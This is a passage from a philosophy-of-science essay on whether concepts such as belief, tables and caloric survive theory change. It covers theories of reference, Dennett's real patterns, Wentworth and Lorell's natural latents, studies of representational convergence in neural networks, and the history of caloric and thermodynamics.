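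Papineau's "yes" assumptions are core commitments, and his "no" assumptions are collateral beliefs. The criterion therefore gives a definite prediction when a "yes" assumption is false, but not when a "perhaps" assumption is. Papineau suspects that the outcome in the "perhaps" cases depends on the scientists. Those who want to be seen as continuing a tradition keep the old term, and those who want to break with the establishment announce that what it named never existed.

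Papineau illustrates this with electricity and caloric, which scientists once took to be fluids that flowed between bodies. Both theories were wrong, yet we say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. The comparison is not exact, since charged particles do move between bodies. But if he is even partly right, counting the surviving words would partly measure the ambitions of the people who chose them.

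### Arguments that go through reference

Bishop and Stich (1998) argue in *The Flight to Reference* that a better theory of reference could not by itself settle the disputed cases. They describe a common form of argument in which a philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that a word does or doesn't refer to anything, and concludes that the thing does or doesn't exist.

People who deny that beliefs exist and people who defend them can both argue in this way, even if they agree that everyday psychology is badly wrong. The deniers start from a descriptive theory of reference and the defenders from a causal one.

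Both sides need a principle such as "something is a belief if and only if 'belief' refers to it" to move from claims about the word "belief" to claims about beliefs. Bishop and Stich accept that reference must satisfy this principle. But anyone who proposes that reference is a particular relation between words and things, such as a causal chain, then has to show that this relation satisfies it. The rival relations connect "belief" to different things, so at most one of them can satisfy the principle. As far as Bishop and Stich know, nobody has tried to show that any of them does.

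Bishop and Stich make the same objection to Philip Kitcher. Like Hao, Kitcher holds that Priestley could refer to oxygen as "dephlogisticated air", but he thinks the term referred to nothing when Priestley meant air from which phlogiston had been removed. Kitcher concludes that Priestley stated some truths about oxygen. Bishop and Stich reply that this assumes a link between Kitcher's theory of reference and truth. Even so, Kitcher's example shows that some of a person's uses of a term can survive a change of theory while others don't.

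Cohnitz thinks philosophers could supply the missing link by comparing theories of reference on the many terms for which nobody disputes whether the thing exists, choosing the theory with the best record, and applying it to "belief". Michael Bishop objects that this would make arguments from reference useful in only a few cases, and that success in easy cases might not carry over to hard ones. Cohnitz answers that the few hard cases may be the ones philosophers care about.

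Michael Devitt and Frank Jackson replied to Stich in a 2009 collection of essays. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich says that Devitt also rejects arguments from reference, but for different reasons, and is more hopeful about finding out what reference is. Devitt would start with obvious examples, such as the word "cat" and cats, and look for what they have in common.

Stich objects that the obvious examples fit both the descriptive and the causal theory. To choose between them, Devitt would need cases like one that Kripke invented, in which a man called Schmitt really proved the theorem that everyone credits to Kurt Gödel. If all someone believes about Gödel is that he proved the theorem, does their use of "Gödel" refer to Gödel or to Schmitt? In a 2004 study by Machery and colleagues, most of the American participants answered Gödel, which fits the causal theory, while most of the Hong Kong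 Chinese participants answered Schmitt, which fits the descriptive theory. Stich admits that this was a single study.

Devitt could accept that there is more than one kind of reference, just as there are two minerals called jade. Stich replies that jewellers who disagree about a stone can have it tested for either mineral. "Phlogiston" had many causal connections with oxygen, but nothing satisfied its description, and no test shows whether the connections or the description determined its reference. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), which Devitt co-wrote, points to a possible test. It reports experiments on how people use a biological term, rather than what they say about reference, and concludes that some terms are probably descriptive, some causal, some ambiguous and some a mixture. Researchers could study current terms this way before any theory changes, but they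 can't run such experiments on the eighteenth-century chemists who used "phlogiston".

Jackson wants to keep arguments from reference. He accepts that words may be related to things in many ways, but thinks that one of these relations matters for questions about existence. He takes language to be a system for making our thoughts public, and the relation that matters is the one that lets it do this. Stich answers that he can wonder whether beliefs exist without saying a word. On Jackson's view, words get their reference from thoughts, so we would still have to know what a thought about belief refers to.

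Someone testing the criterion shouldn't have to choose a theory of reference first, just as a physicist doesn't have to choose one before deciding whether black holes exist.

### Belief as an unsettled case

In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if certain connectionist models of memory were correct, there would be no beliefs. These models are networks of simple units that store all their information across the same set of connections. The argument assumes that beliefs, as we ordinarily think of them, are separate states that can each cause a person to do or conclude something.

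Ramsey, Stich and Garon give the example of Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, it could be that only the belief about the train led him to this conclusion, even though he also had the belief about the hotel. In the connectionist models, no separate part of the network stores either belief, so they argue that nothing could make it true that one was active and the other wasn't.

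Andy Clark replied that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it, which can be true whatever the network looks like. Stich points out that without the belief about the train, Clouseau might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Under Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not count as a cause, although it was one. Other critics think that a more sophisticated analysis could identify which pieces of stored information are active.

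Another defence is that everyday psychology was never committed to separate inner states. Terence Horgan and George Graham, among others, describe it as an "austere" theory that assumes very little about the brain and so is compatible with most of what neuroscientists might discover. Bogdan (2015) denies that it is a theory of how the mind works and regards it as a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a concept can be empty without belonging to a theory, as the concept of a cherub presumably is. Bogdan therefore also needs to show that the concept of belief implies nothing about how the mind is built, and he does argue this.

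The criterion predicts that the concept of belief will collapse if separate inner states are one of its core commitments and the connectionist models are correct. If everyday psychology is austere, the concept should survive. Papineau considers a third possibility, that the assumption of separate inner states has no settled status, in which case connectionism would leave it indeterminate whether there are beliefs. Because of the hindsight problem, evidence from before the dispute would be worth more than either side's present description of the concept.

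### What carries over

Stich ends his 1991 paper by suggesting that it is interesting to know how much of everyday psychology a better science disputes, but quixotic to go on to ask whether its terms refer. Papineau notes that when scientists reject part of a theory, they can always say what they still believe without using the disputed term. Ingo Brigandt, whose work Tümkaya cites, describes a scientific concept by the inferences people make with it and the purpose it serves, as well as by what it refers to. These suggestions lead to a measure of survival that does not depend on the word or on a theory of reference. It consists of three questions:

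- **Inferences:** Which of the conclusions that people drew with the concept does the improved account still support?
- **Explanations:** What did people use the concept to explain, and does anything like the original explanation still work?
- **Practical uses:** What could people achieve by relying on the concept, and can they still achieve it?

The concept of light does well on all three. People can still infer where a shadow will fall, explain why a dark room is hard to see in, and make lenses. The concept of demons does badly. We can still infer that someone who has had fits may well have more, but that inference never depended on demons. Demons no longer explain the fits, and we have no reason to expect an exorcism to work by expelling a spirit.

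The concept of simultaneity loses one important inference, from "these events are simultaneous for me" to "they are simultaneous for everyone". The rest of the concept is accurate enough for everyday purposes, such as arranging to meet for lunch. Once we know this, it matters little whether we say the old concept survived or a similar one replaced it.

We can ask the same questions about belief before settling whether it exists. If the connectionist argument is right, we could no longer say which of Clouseau's beliefs led him to his conclusion, but we could still predict that someone who wants a beer and thinks there is one in the fridge will probably go to the fridge. Stich has since observed that several successful branches of psychology appear to rely on beliefs and desires, including research on biased judgement and on how children learn to understand other minds. He warns that they may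 be using a different notion from the everyday one, but much of the concept's practical value would remain.

To use the measure fairly, a researcher would list a concept's inferences, explanations and uses from sources written before the theory changed, leaving out any that people could have had without the concept. The concept has collapsed if almost nothing on the list carries over, and it has survived if most of the list does. Inferences can't be counted exactly, so many results will be mixed, and the researcher should report them that way.

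A total would also mislead us about goals, because a goal may depend on a single item. If a judge wants to punish only the person whose belief in a lie caused a riot, she needs to know which belief caused what. If the connectionist argument is right, she can no longer infer this, even if nearly everything else about belief survives.

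## Why some concepts survive finer physics: regularities and coarse-graining

The criterion's second prediction relies on the fact that a new theory must fit the observations the old theory got right, including any regularities in them. This doesn't settle what counts as a regularity, or whether the new theory must contain anything that corresponds to the old concept.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is real and not merely apparent. He presents six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to form five black bars, and adding random noise. One frame has so much noise that nobody can see the bars.

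Anyone can transmit a frame by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map. Most of the frames can also be sent in a shorter message that describes the bars and lists the dots that don't fit. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that the message is no shorter than the bit map. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern whenever some description of them is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has found it yet.

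People also use patterns to make predictions, and can often tolerate errors. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the simple bars and allows for the noise. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to do much more calculation. Both get rich, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. Astrology fails this test because nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns.

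John Conway's Game of Life shows how a pattern can be real without being fundamental. It consists of a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rule, and no cell ever moves. But someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be much later without calculating the state of any cell, as long as nothing gets in its way.

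Players can build larger things out of gliders and similar shapes, including a working computer. A self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about ten trillion cells. If the computer were playing chess, the easiest way to predict its next move would be to look for a good one.

Suppose a player who knows only about gliders discovers the cells. The cells provide a more accurate description, but the glider shortcut still works, and the player can now see why. Physicists were in much the same position when they discovered that tables consist of atoms. The atomic description was closer to the bit map, but people could not use it for everyday decisions such as where to put a plate.

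But a real pattern doesn't guarantee that a concept survives. People may find a better pattern and switch to it, and Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires in this way. Dennett would bet against this, because a more accurate description of the brain would take so much more calculation, but he admits that it could happen. The example of Jones and Brown also shows that two people can use different patterns in the same data, so later theorists might not need ours. And chemists who explained burning by phlogiston had found a real pattern, since they could predict the results of many experiments without listing them one by one, even though phlogiston didn't exist.

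### What a later model must contain

A gas is the standard example of a pattern that later theorists could hardly avoid. *The Plan* (2025), a research update by John Wentworth, explains that collisions between molecules multiply any uncertainty about how fast the molecules are moving. Soon an observer can predict the gas only from quantities that the collisions don't change, namely the total energy (or the temperature), the number of molecules and the volume of the container. Wentworth argues that this would be true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

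Describing the gas by these three quantities is an example of coarse-graining, which ignores fine detail and keeps only what matters at a larger scale. Here the behaviour of the gas, rather than the observer's habits of thought, determines what is worth keeping.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) generalizes the idea. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models make predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the states of two separate regions of the gas. Each model uses a latent variable, a quantity the agent infers rather than observes directly, to explain why the observations are related. Alice's variable, $\Lambda^A$, may be completely different from Bob's, $\Lambda^B$. Alice could be a scientist working today, and Bob a scientist with a theory that nobody has thought of yet. Alice wants to be sure that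 her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whatever his turns out to be.

Wentworth and Lorell make two assumptions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to every combination of observations.
- **Mediation:** Each agent's latent variable explains all the dependence between the observations. Once we know its value, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

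Alice gets her guarantee if her variable also meets a third condition:

- **Redundancy:** Either observation on its own is enough to determine $\Lambda^A$.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas comes close. We can measure it in either of two regions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one region by observing those in the other.

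The main theorem is that a variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. The exact case has a short proof:

1. Since Alice's variable is redundant, we can calculate it from $X_1$ by some function $f_1$, and from $X_2$ by some function $f_2$. The two results are always equal.
2. Bob's variable mediates, so once we know its value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Therefore $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
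3. Two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither of them varies. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's has just one possible value.

Alice's variable is therefore a function of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, if her variable mediates, it must be redundant for this to be guaranteed. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$. So if Alice can calculate her variable from whatever Bob chooses, she can calculate it from either observation alone, which is what redundancy means. The assumption that her variable mediates is necessary, as readers of the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out. Without it, she could choose a constant, which anyone can calculate from anything but which explains nothing.

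The guarantee is only that Bob's variable determines Alice's. Bob's variable might record the position and speed of every molecule, and Alice couldn't recover all of that from the temperature. If both variables are natural latents, however, each determines the other.

This result offers a way around the hindsight problem, because Alice can check mediation and redundancy in her own model without knowing anything about Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether their work is likely to carry over into unknown future theories, which is the kind of test Stanford was looking for.

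### The coin example

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question with even odds has 1 bit of entropy, and a question with a known answer has 0.

In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and at first treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

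The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because if Carol knew the bias, she could learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The winning side is approximately redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches but may differ if the coin is nearly fair.

If Carol sees only the second batch, her remaining uncertainty about the winner of the first averages 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about 0.06 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in serious doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That covers about 6% of the possibilities, and in those cases the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit.

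The theorem then limits how uncertain the winner can be for someone who knows the bias:

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}} \approx 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}.$$

The same limit applies to any other variable that fully explains why the batches resemble each other. Carol started with 1 bit of uncertainty about the winner, so every such variable must remove at least 88% of it. The limit is conservative, since knowing the bias actually leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty.

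### What the theorem leaves out

New theories usually replace old ones because their predictions differ somewhere, but the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the relevant observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post that came out of Wentworth's own research, gives a counterexample in which near-agreement isn't enough. Alice is almost certain that a cable carrying a million bits works and its output copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion.

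Alice's and Bob's models are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare models. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's contains no information. The post later proves a weaker guarantee for one way of constructing the latents, and calls the bound mediocre. One reader replied that this may not need fixing, because a short paper about a decisive experiment can also change how researchers divide up a system.

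Alice therefore has to judge which of her predictions will still hold in a later theory. This is fairly easy for the air pressure in a tyre, which engineers have measured many times, but much harder for conditions nobody has observed.

The conditions are also harder to satisfy than the gas example suggests. Two posts from 2026 connect them to older work in information theory. In *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, Alice and Bob each see a copy of the same fair coin flip, so they share 1 bit and either of them can report it. If there is a 1% chance that a new random flip replaces Bob's copy, their observations still share 0.955 bits. But there is no longer any informative variable that Alice and Bob can each calculate with certainty from their own observation.

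In *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, the observations are two noisy measurements that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Here, a latent variable's redundancy error is how much one measurement would still tell us about it after we had seen the other. If the variable leaves a correlation of $r$ unexplained, the smallest possible errors are

$$\text{mediation error} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-r^2), \qquad \text{redundancy error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}.$$

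A variable that explains everything ($r = 0$) has a redundancy error that approaches half a bit as the measurements become almost identical. The same half bit appears in the post's example of a biased die that Alice and Bob each roll many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however many rolls she already has.

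For nearly identical measurements, the best compromise leaves both errors at about 0.21 bits. This hardly matters if the measurements share many bits, as two careful measurements of temperature do. But if their correlation is 0.5, they share just 0.21 bits, and a variable that fully explains the correlation has a redundancy error of 0.29 bits for each measurement. The formulas apply only to normal distributions, and the series' *Introduction* says the universe isn't even approximately normally distributed. Still, they suggest that Alice's guarantee is most useful for strong regularities and of very little use for weak ones.

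Even a perfect natural latent may not be what its users think it is. Suppose everyone in a village knows which women have a reputation for witchcraft. We could learn a woman's reputation from any one of her neighbours, and it might explain why their accusations agree. Her reputation would then be a natural latent, and a later historian with a good model of the accusations could recover it. But the villagers believe they are talking about a woman who causes disease by magic, and no such woman exists. The theorem concerns what a variable tracks, not what people believe about it, so someone could track temperature perfectly and still believe that heat is a fluid.

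The theorem therefore doesn't show whether people will say that the old concept applied to anything, and it doesn't guarantee the inferences people drew with the concept. According to *The Plan*, natural latents may reveal which variables should appear in large-scale laws, but they reveal little about the laws themselves.

Human values raise a further difficulty. In a comment on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects much less overlap for concepts that depend on the thinker's make-up, such as "easy to understand", and he thinks human values are largely of this kind. Another reader answered that an AI system would still need to represent human values in order to predict people. That seems right, but the system would have to observe people closely, and many things people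 care about leave no reliable trace in ordinary observations, such as whether one of two friends in a photograph is secretly lonely.

### Do separately trained models converge?

If natural latents are common, systems that learn separately about the same world should often arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell cite neural network research as evidence that they do. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. The groupings became more similar as the models became more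 capable.

Some of this apparent convergence may come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several similarity scores rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. For instance, deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match between two layers will be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs of inputs, then corrected for it. The trend largely disappeared from scores that compare the whole arrangement of points. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

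*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between relationships and distances, but finds that the shared relationships extend beyond small neighbourhoods. Its evidence includes the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the earlier result. They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend, and they conclude that convergence on the whole arrangement is still an open question.

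*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in how they process their inputs, but this similarity didn't extend to how they reason. Untrained networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity must come from the design of the networks rather than from the world.

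Researchers have also compared individual features using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs.

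The differences may be less serious than this figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the useful information. Those that don't reappear often divide the same small region of the network's activity differently. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single set of features for four language models, and it captured 96.6% as much of the variation in their activity as separate sets did. This shows that one set of features can describe all four models, but because the training rewarded sharing, it doesn't show that each model would have produced that set on its own.

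On balance, separately trained networks seem to match fairly well in which things they represent as similar, and less well in where they separate one concept from the next. Even the match in similarity is weak evidence about future theories, because these networks learned from text and pictures made by people. They may reproduce our mistakes, so a feature that all of them learned could still track the wrong thing.

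### Are there tables?

The table is the favourite example of a concept that survives finer physics. But the physicist Arthur Eddington began *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) by saying he had two tables. The familiar table was coloured, lasting and above all substantial, while the scientific table was mostly empty space with electric charges rushing about in it. He wrote that, according to modern physics, only the scientific table was really there.

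Eddington also explained that the scientific table held up his writing paper as well as the familiar one did, because its particles kept striking the paper from below. He had to give up a picture of what tables are like, but he could still use a table for everything he had before. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied in 1937 that people learn the word "solid" from things like tables and planks. If a plank isn't solid, she argued, we no longer know what the word means. On her view, physics explains what makes a table solid and doesn't show that it isn't.

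Several philosophers have since argued that there are no tables at all:

- **Peter Unger**, in *There Are No Ordinary Things* (1979), argues that removing one atom from an ordinary object, as harmlessly as possible, never makes the difference between having such an object and not having one. If we start with a table and keep removing atoms, we should therefore still have a table when there are none left. Since this is absurd, Unger concludes that there was no table to begin with.
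- **Peter van Inwagen**, in *Material Beings* (1990), asks when several things make up a further thing. His answer is that they do so only when their activity constitutes a life. There are therefore living organisms, but where we think there is a table there are only particles "arranged tablewise".
- **Trenton Merricks**, in *Objects and Persons* (2001), considers a baseball that breaks a window. The atoms, acting together, are enough to break it, so the baseball would have nothing left to do. He concludes that there are no baseballs, and he treats other lifeless objects in the same way.

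None of these arguments depends on a discovery in physics. Unger could have removed crumbs of wood instead of atoms, and the other two arguments work for small parts of any kind. If the arguments are sound, "table" applied to nothing even before anyone knew about electrons, so they don't show that finer physics can make a descriptive concept collapse.

They also leave people's practices intact. Van Inwagen thinks that someone who says there are two chairs in the next room can be saying something true, much as an astronomer can truly say that the sun has moved behind the trees. Merricks thinks such statements are false but "nearly as good as true". Almost all the inferences, explanations and practical uses carry over, so a carpenter persuaded by van Inwagen would work as before.

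Amie Thomasson defends tables more directly in *Ordinary Objects* (2007). She argues that, by the rules for using the word "table", particles arranged tablewise are enough for there to be a table. Accepting the particles but denying the table is like accepting that there is a left glove and a matching right glove but denying that there is a pair. For the same reason, the baseball and its atoms aren't rival causes of the window breaking. And calling something a table doesn't imply that it is free of empty space, so physics hasn't contradicted that description.

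Consulting the rules for a word may seem too easy a way to establish that something exists. If the only requirement for calling a woman a "witch" had been that her neighbour fell ill after a quarrel, there would have been many witches. Thomasson can answer that people also required magic. But then her defence of tables depends on what people required of a table, which raises the hindsight problem again.

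In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius argued that even rock contains empty space, since water seeps through the roofs of caves, but he still called it rock. People also accept tables made of wickerwork or with hollow tops. Minor failures and doubtful cases like these show that a belief is collateral, and for solidity, at least, someone could have collected them centuries before Eddington.

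The natural latent conditions give another reason to expect tables to survive, but mainly as individual objects. Each half of a particular table shows the table's position and orientation, which explain why the halves move together. Any later theory that explains the same movements must contain that information. Whether the object is a table, a bench or a small stage depends largely on what people do with it. A commenter on *The Plan* made the related complaint that the theory conflates particular objects with kinds such as "tree". A robot meant to keep one particular object in the kitchen could therefore rely on the theorem, but a robot meant to make more tables would also need a concept of how people use them.

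## Heat as a test case: caloric and temperature

Caloric and temperature can't confirm the criterion, because it came from cases like them. But they do count against it, because caloric had good regularities behind it and temperature came with a false theory of its own.

### What caloric explained

In Lavoisier's theory, caloric was an elastic fluid with no weight. Its particles repelled one another and attracted the particles of ordinary matter. Caloric flowed from warmer bodies to colder ones, and the total amount never changed.

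*A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) lists several things that supporters of the caloric theory could explain. According to the theory, a heated body expands because the added caloric particles push each other apart. Bodies in contact end up equally warm because caloric flows from one to the other until they balance.

The Scottish chemist Joseph Black applied heat to melting ice and found that neither the ice nor the meltwater got warmer. He concluded that the caloric had combined with the particles of water and become "latent", so it no longer affected a thermometer. Votsis and Schurz call this explanation ad hoc, since Black had no independent evidence that anything combined with the water. Physicists still speak of latent heat, but now say the energy goes into breaking the bonds between molecules.

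Black also made a clear distinction between temperature and quantity of heat. As Fenby explains in *Heat* (1987), a thermometer measures the first, while people thought of the second as a conserved quantity. The distinction lets us predict what happens when we pour 1 kg of water at 80 °C into 2 kg of water at 20 °C. A kilocalorie is the heat that warms 1 kg of water by 1 °C. If the mixture settles at a temperature $T$, the hot water has lost $1 \times (80 - T)$ kilocalories and the cold water has gained $2 \times (T - 20)$. If heat is conserved, these are equal:

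$$80 - T = 2(T - 20), \qquad T = 40\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

The prediction is correct, apart from small losses to the container and the air. It depends on heat being conserved while the water mixes, but not on heat being a fluid. So the concept of caloric combined a false theory with a real regularity, as the ether did and the witches who supposedly caused disease did not.

### Sound and steam

Newton calculated the speed of sound by assuming that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it. By Boyle's law, reducing the volume by 1% then raises the pressure by 1%, which gave a speed about 16% too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that the compression is too quick for the heat to escape, so the air warms up and its pressure rises more. The pressure has to rise by 1.41% for the calculated speed to match the measured one.

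In 1816 Laplace announced a proof that this 1.41 must equal the ratio of air's specific heat when it is free to expand as it warms to its specific heat at constant volume. The physicist Hugh Callendar points out in *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* (1910) that the result follows from the definitions of the quantities, whatever heat is. In Laplace's day it seemed strong evidence for caloric, because nobody could explain it on the rival theory that heat is motion.

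Laplace also made a prediction that did rely on caloric, about how the specific heat of air should change with pressure. François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard had measured it as 0.267 at a pressure of 740 mm of mercury and 0.245 at 1,000 mm. Given the first figure, Laplace's formula yields the second almost exactly. But about forty years later Victor Regnault found that the specific heat of air hardly depends on pressure, so the prediction was false and had been confirmed only because of an experimental error. Callendar doubts that the prediction strictly followed from the caloric theory, so its failure doesn't count clearly against caloric either.

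In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water wheel. Water does work by falling to a lower level, and caloric does work by passing from a hot boiler to a cold condenser. Carnot argued that the most work anyone can get from a given amount of heat depends only on these two temperatures, and not on whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol. His argument concerns an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to return heat to the boiler:

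1. Suppose some other engine could get more work from the same heat.
2. We could use part of that work to run the ideal engine backwards and put the heat back in the boiler.
3. We would have work left over and would have used no fuel, and we could repeat this for ever.

Carnot took this to be impossible. He also checked his conclusion against the available measurements. He calculated that at 78.7 °C a kilocalorie would yield 1.230 kilogrammetres of work per degree of temperature difference with alcohol vapour, and 1.212 with steam. (A kilogrammetre is the work needed to lift 1 kg by 1 m.) Engineers still use Carnot's principle.

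### Where conservation fails

Everyone knew that rubbing things together makes them hot. According to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Exploring the science and history of thermodynamics*, caloric theorists treated this as something to explain, not as a contradiction of their theory. They usually explained that friction squeezes out caloric already in the material.

Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported a test of this explanation in 1798. He bored metal with a blunt tool and brought 26.5 pounds of cold water to the boil in two and a half hours. The boring produced only 4,145 grains of metal powder, or about 0.6 pounds. If the heat had come out of the powder, each pound of powder must have released enough to boil about 45 pounds of water. Yet the powder needed as much heat to warm by one degree as the same weight of solid metal, so there was no sign that its capacity for heat had changed.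 The supply of heat also seemed inexhaustible.

Callendar notes that this wasn't quite conclusive, because Rumford could not measure the total heat in the powder. He thinks Humphry Davy's 1799 experiment was stronger. Davy melted two blocks of ice by rubbing them together. Ice has to absorb heat to become water, so friction could not have produced the water by squeezing heat out of the ice.

In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to heat water by friction. His results ranged from about 417 to 450 kilogrammetres per kilogram of water per degree. The accepted figure is 427, or about 4,190 joules. Suppose we stir the 3 kg of water from the mixing example until it warms from 40 °C to 41 °C. This takes about 1,280 kilogrammetres, which we could get by letting a 100 kg weight fall 12.8 m. The water gains three kilocalories, although no heat has flowed into it from anything warmer.

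Steam engines break the conservation rule in the opposite direction, because some of the heat that leaves the boiler turns into work. If an ideal engine takes 373 joules from a boiler at 373 kelvin (100 °C), it does 100 joules of work and passes only 273 joules to a condenser at 273 kelvin (0 °C). But the heat divided by the absolute temperature is the same at both ends, since 373/373 = 273/273. Rudolf Clausius named this quantity entropy. In an ideal engine, entropy behaves as caloric was supposed to, since it passes from the boiler to the condenser unchanged in amount.

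We can see the difference by bringing the same two lots of water to a common temperature in two ways, by mixing them and by running an ideal engine between them.

| | Mixing | Ideal engine |
|---|---|---|
| Final temperature | 40.0 °C | 38.8 °C |
| Energy lost by the hot water | 167 kJ | 173 kJ |
| Energy gained by the cold water | 167 kJ | 157 kJ |
| Work done | 0 | 15 kJ |
| Entropy lost by the hot water | 503 J/K | 520 J/K |
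| Entropy gained by the cold water | 553 J/K | 520 J/K |

Mixing, as in Black's experiments, conserves heat energy and increases entropy, whereas Carnot's engine conserves entropy and turns some of the heat energy into work. Lunn (1919), in *The Measurement of Heat and the Scope of Carnot's Principle*, concludes that "caloric" covered both conserved quantities. Lunn thinks Carnot's only important mistake was to use figures that others had measured as energy where his theory needed entropy.

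Experiments most directly contradicted caloric theory's assumption that a single quantity of heat is conserved in both mixtures and engines. Someone who held that assumption without believing heat was a fluid would have made the same wrong predictions. The textbook explanation, that caloric failed because heat isn't a substance, leaves this assumption out, as does any account that lists only "heat is a fluid" as the false theory built into caloric.

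### Did the successes depend on the fluid?

Larry Laudan included caloric in a list of successful but false theories, which he used to argue that the success of present theories doesn't show they are true. *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (Psillos, 1994) replies that the caloric theory's successes never depended on heat being a material substance. The laws of calorimetry, the laws of rapid compression and Carnot's theory were approximately true, and physicists can derive them from modern thermodynamics. According to Psillos, the founders of thermodynamics identified and kept the true parts of the caloric theory.

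Hasok Chang disagrees. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), he argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, and that later physicists rejected them. He adds that when part of a theory survives, that does not prove the part is true.

Two of caloric theory's successes, the mixing calculation and Laplace's account of sound, support Psillos because neither depends on heat being a fluid. Another, the explanation of thermal expansion, favours Chang because it relied on repulsion between caloric particles, which do not exist.

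Votsis and Schurz reply that the explanation of expansion still had the right structure. On the caloric theory, adding heat increases the volume by strengthening a repulsive force. On the modern theory, it does so by making the molecules hit the boundary harder and more often. They also object that Chang doesn't discuss expansion or latent heat. But "something pushes outwards more strongly when heat is added" is a thin claim, and it isn't surprising that a later theory includes it.

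Kyle Stanford partly sides with Chang. In *No Refuge for Realism*, he thinks the details of the caloric case refute Psillos's way of identifying the idle parts of a theory. Elsamahi's *A Critique of Localized Realism* (2005) also criticises Psillos's history. Cañas would decide between the two sides by asking which better represents what Black and Lavoisier wrote about whether heat is material.

The criterion, though, depends on whether people would have kept talking about caloric if they had stopped believing in the fluid, which isn't quite what Psillos and Chang disagree about. People can readily drop a belief that helped them reach a correct prediction, or cling to one that didn't help.

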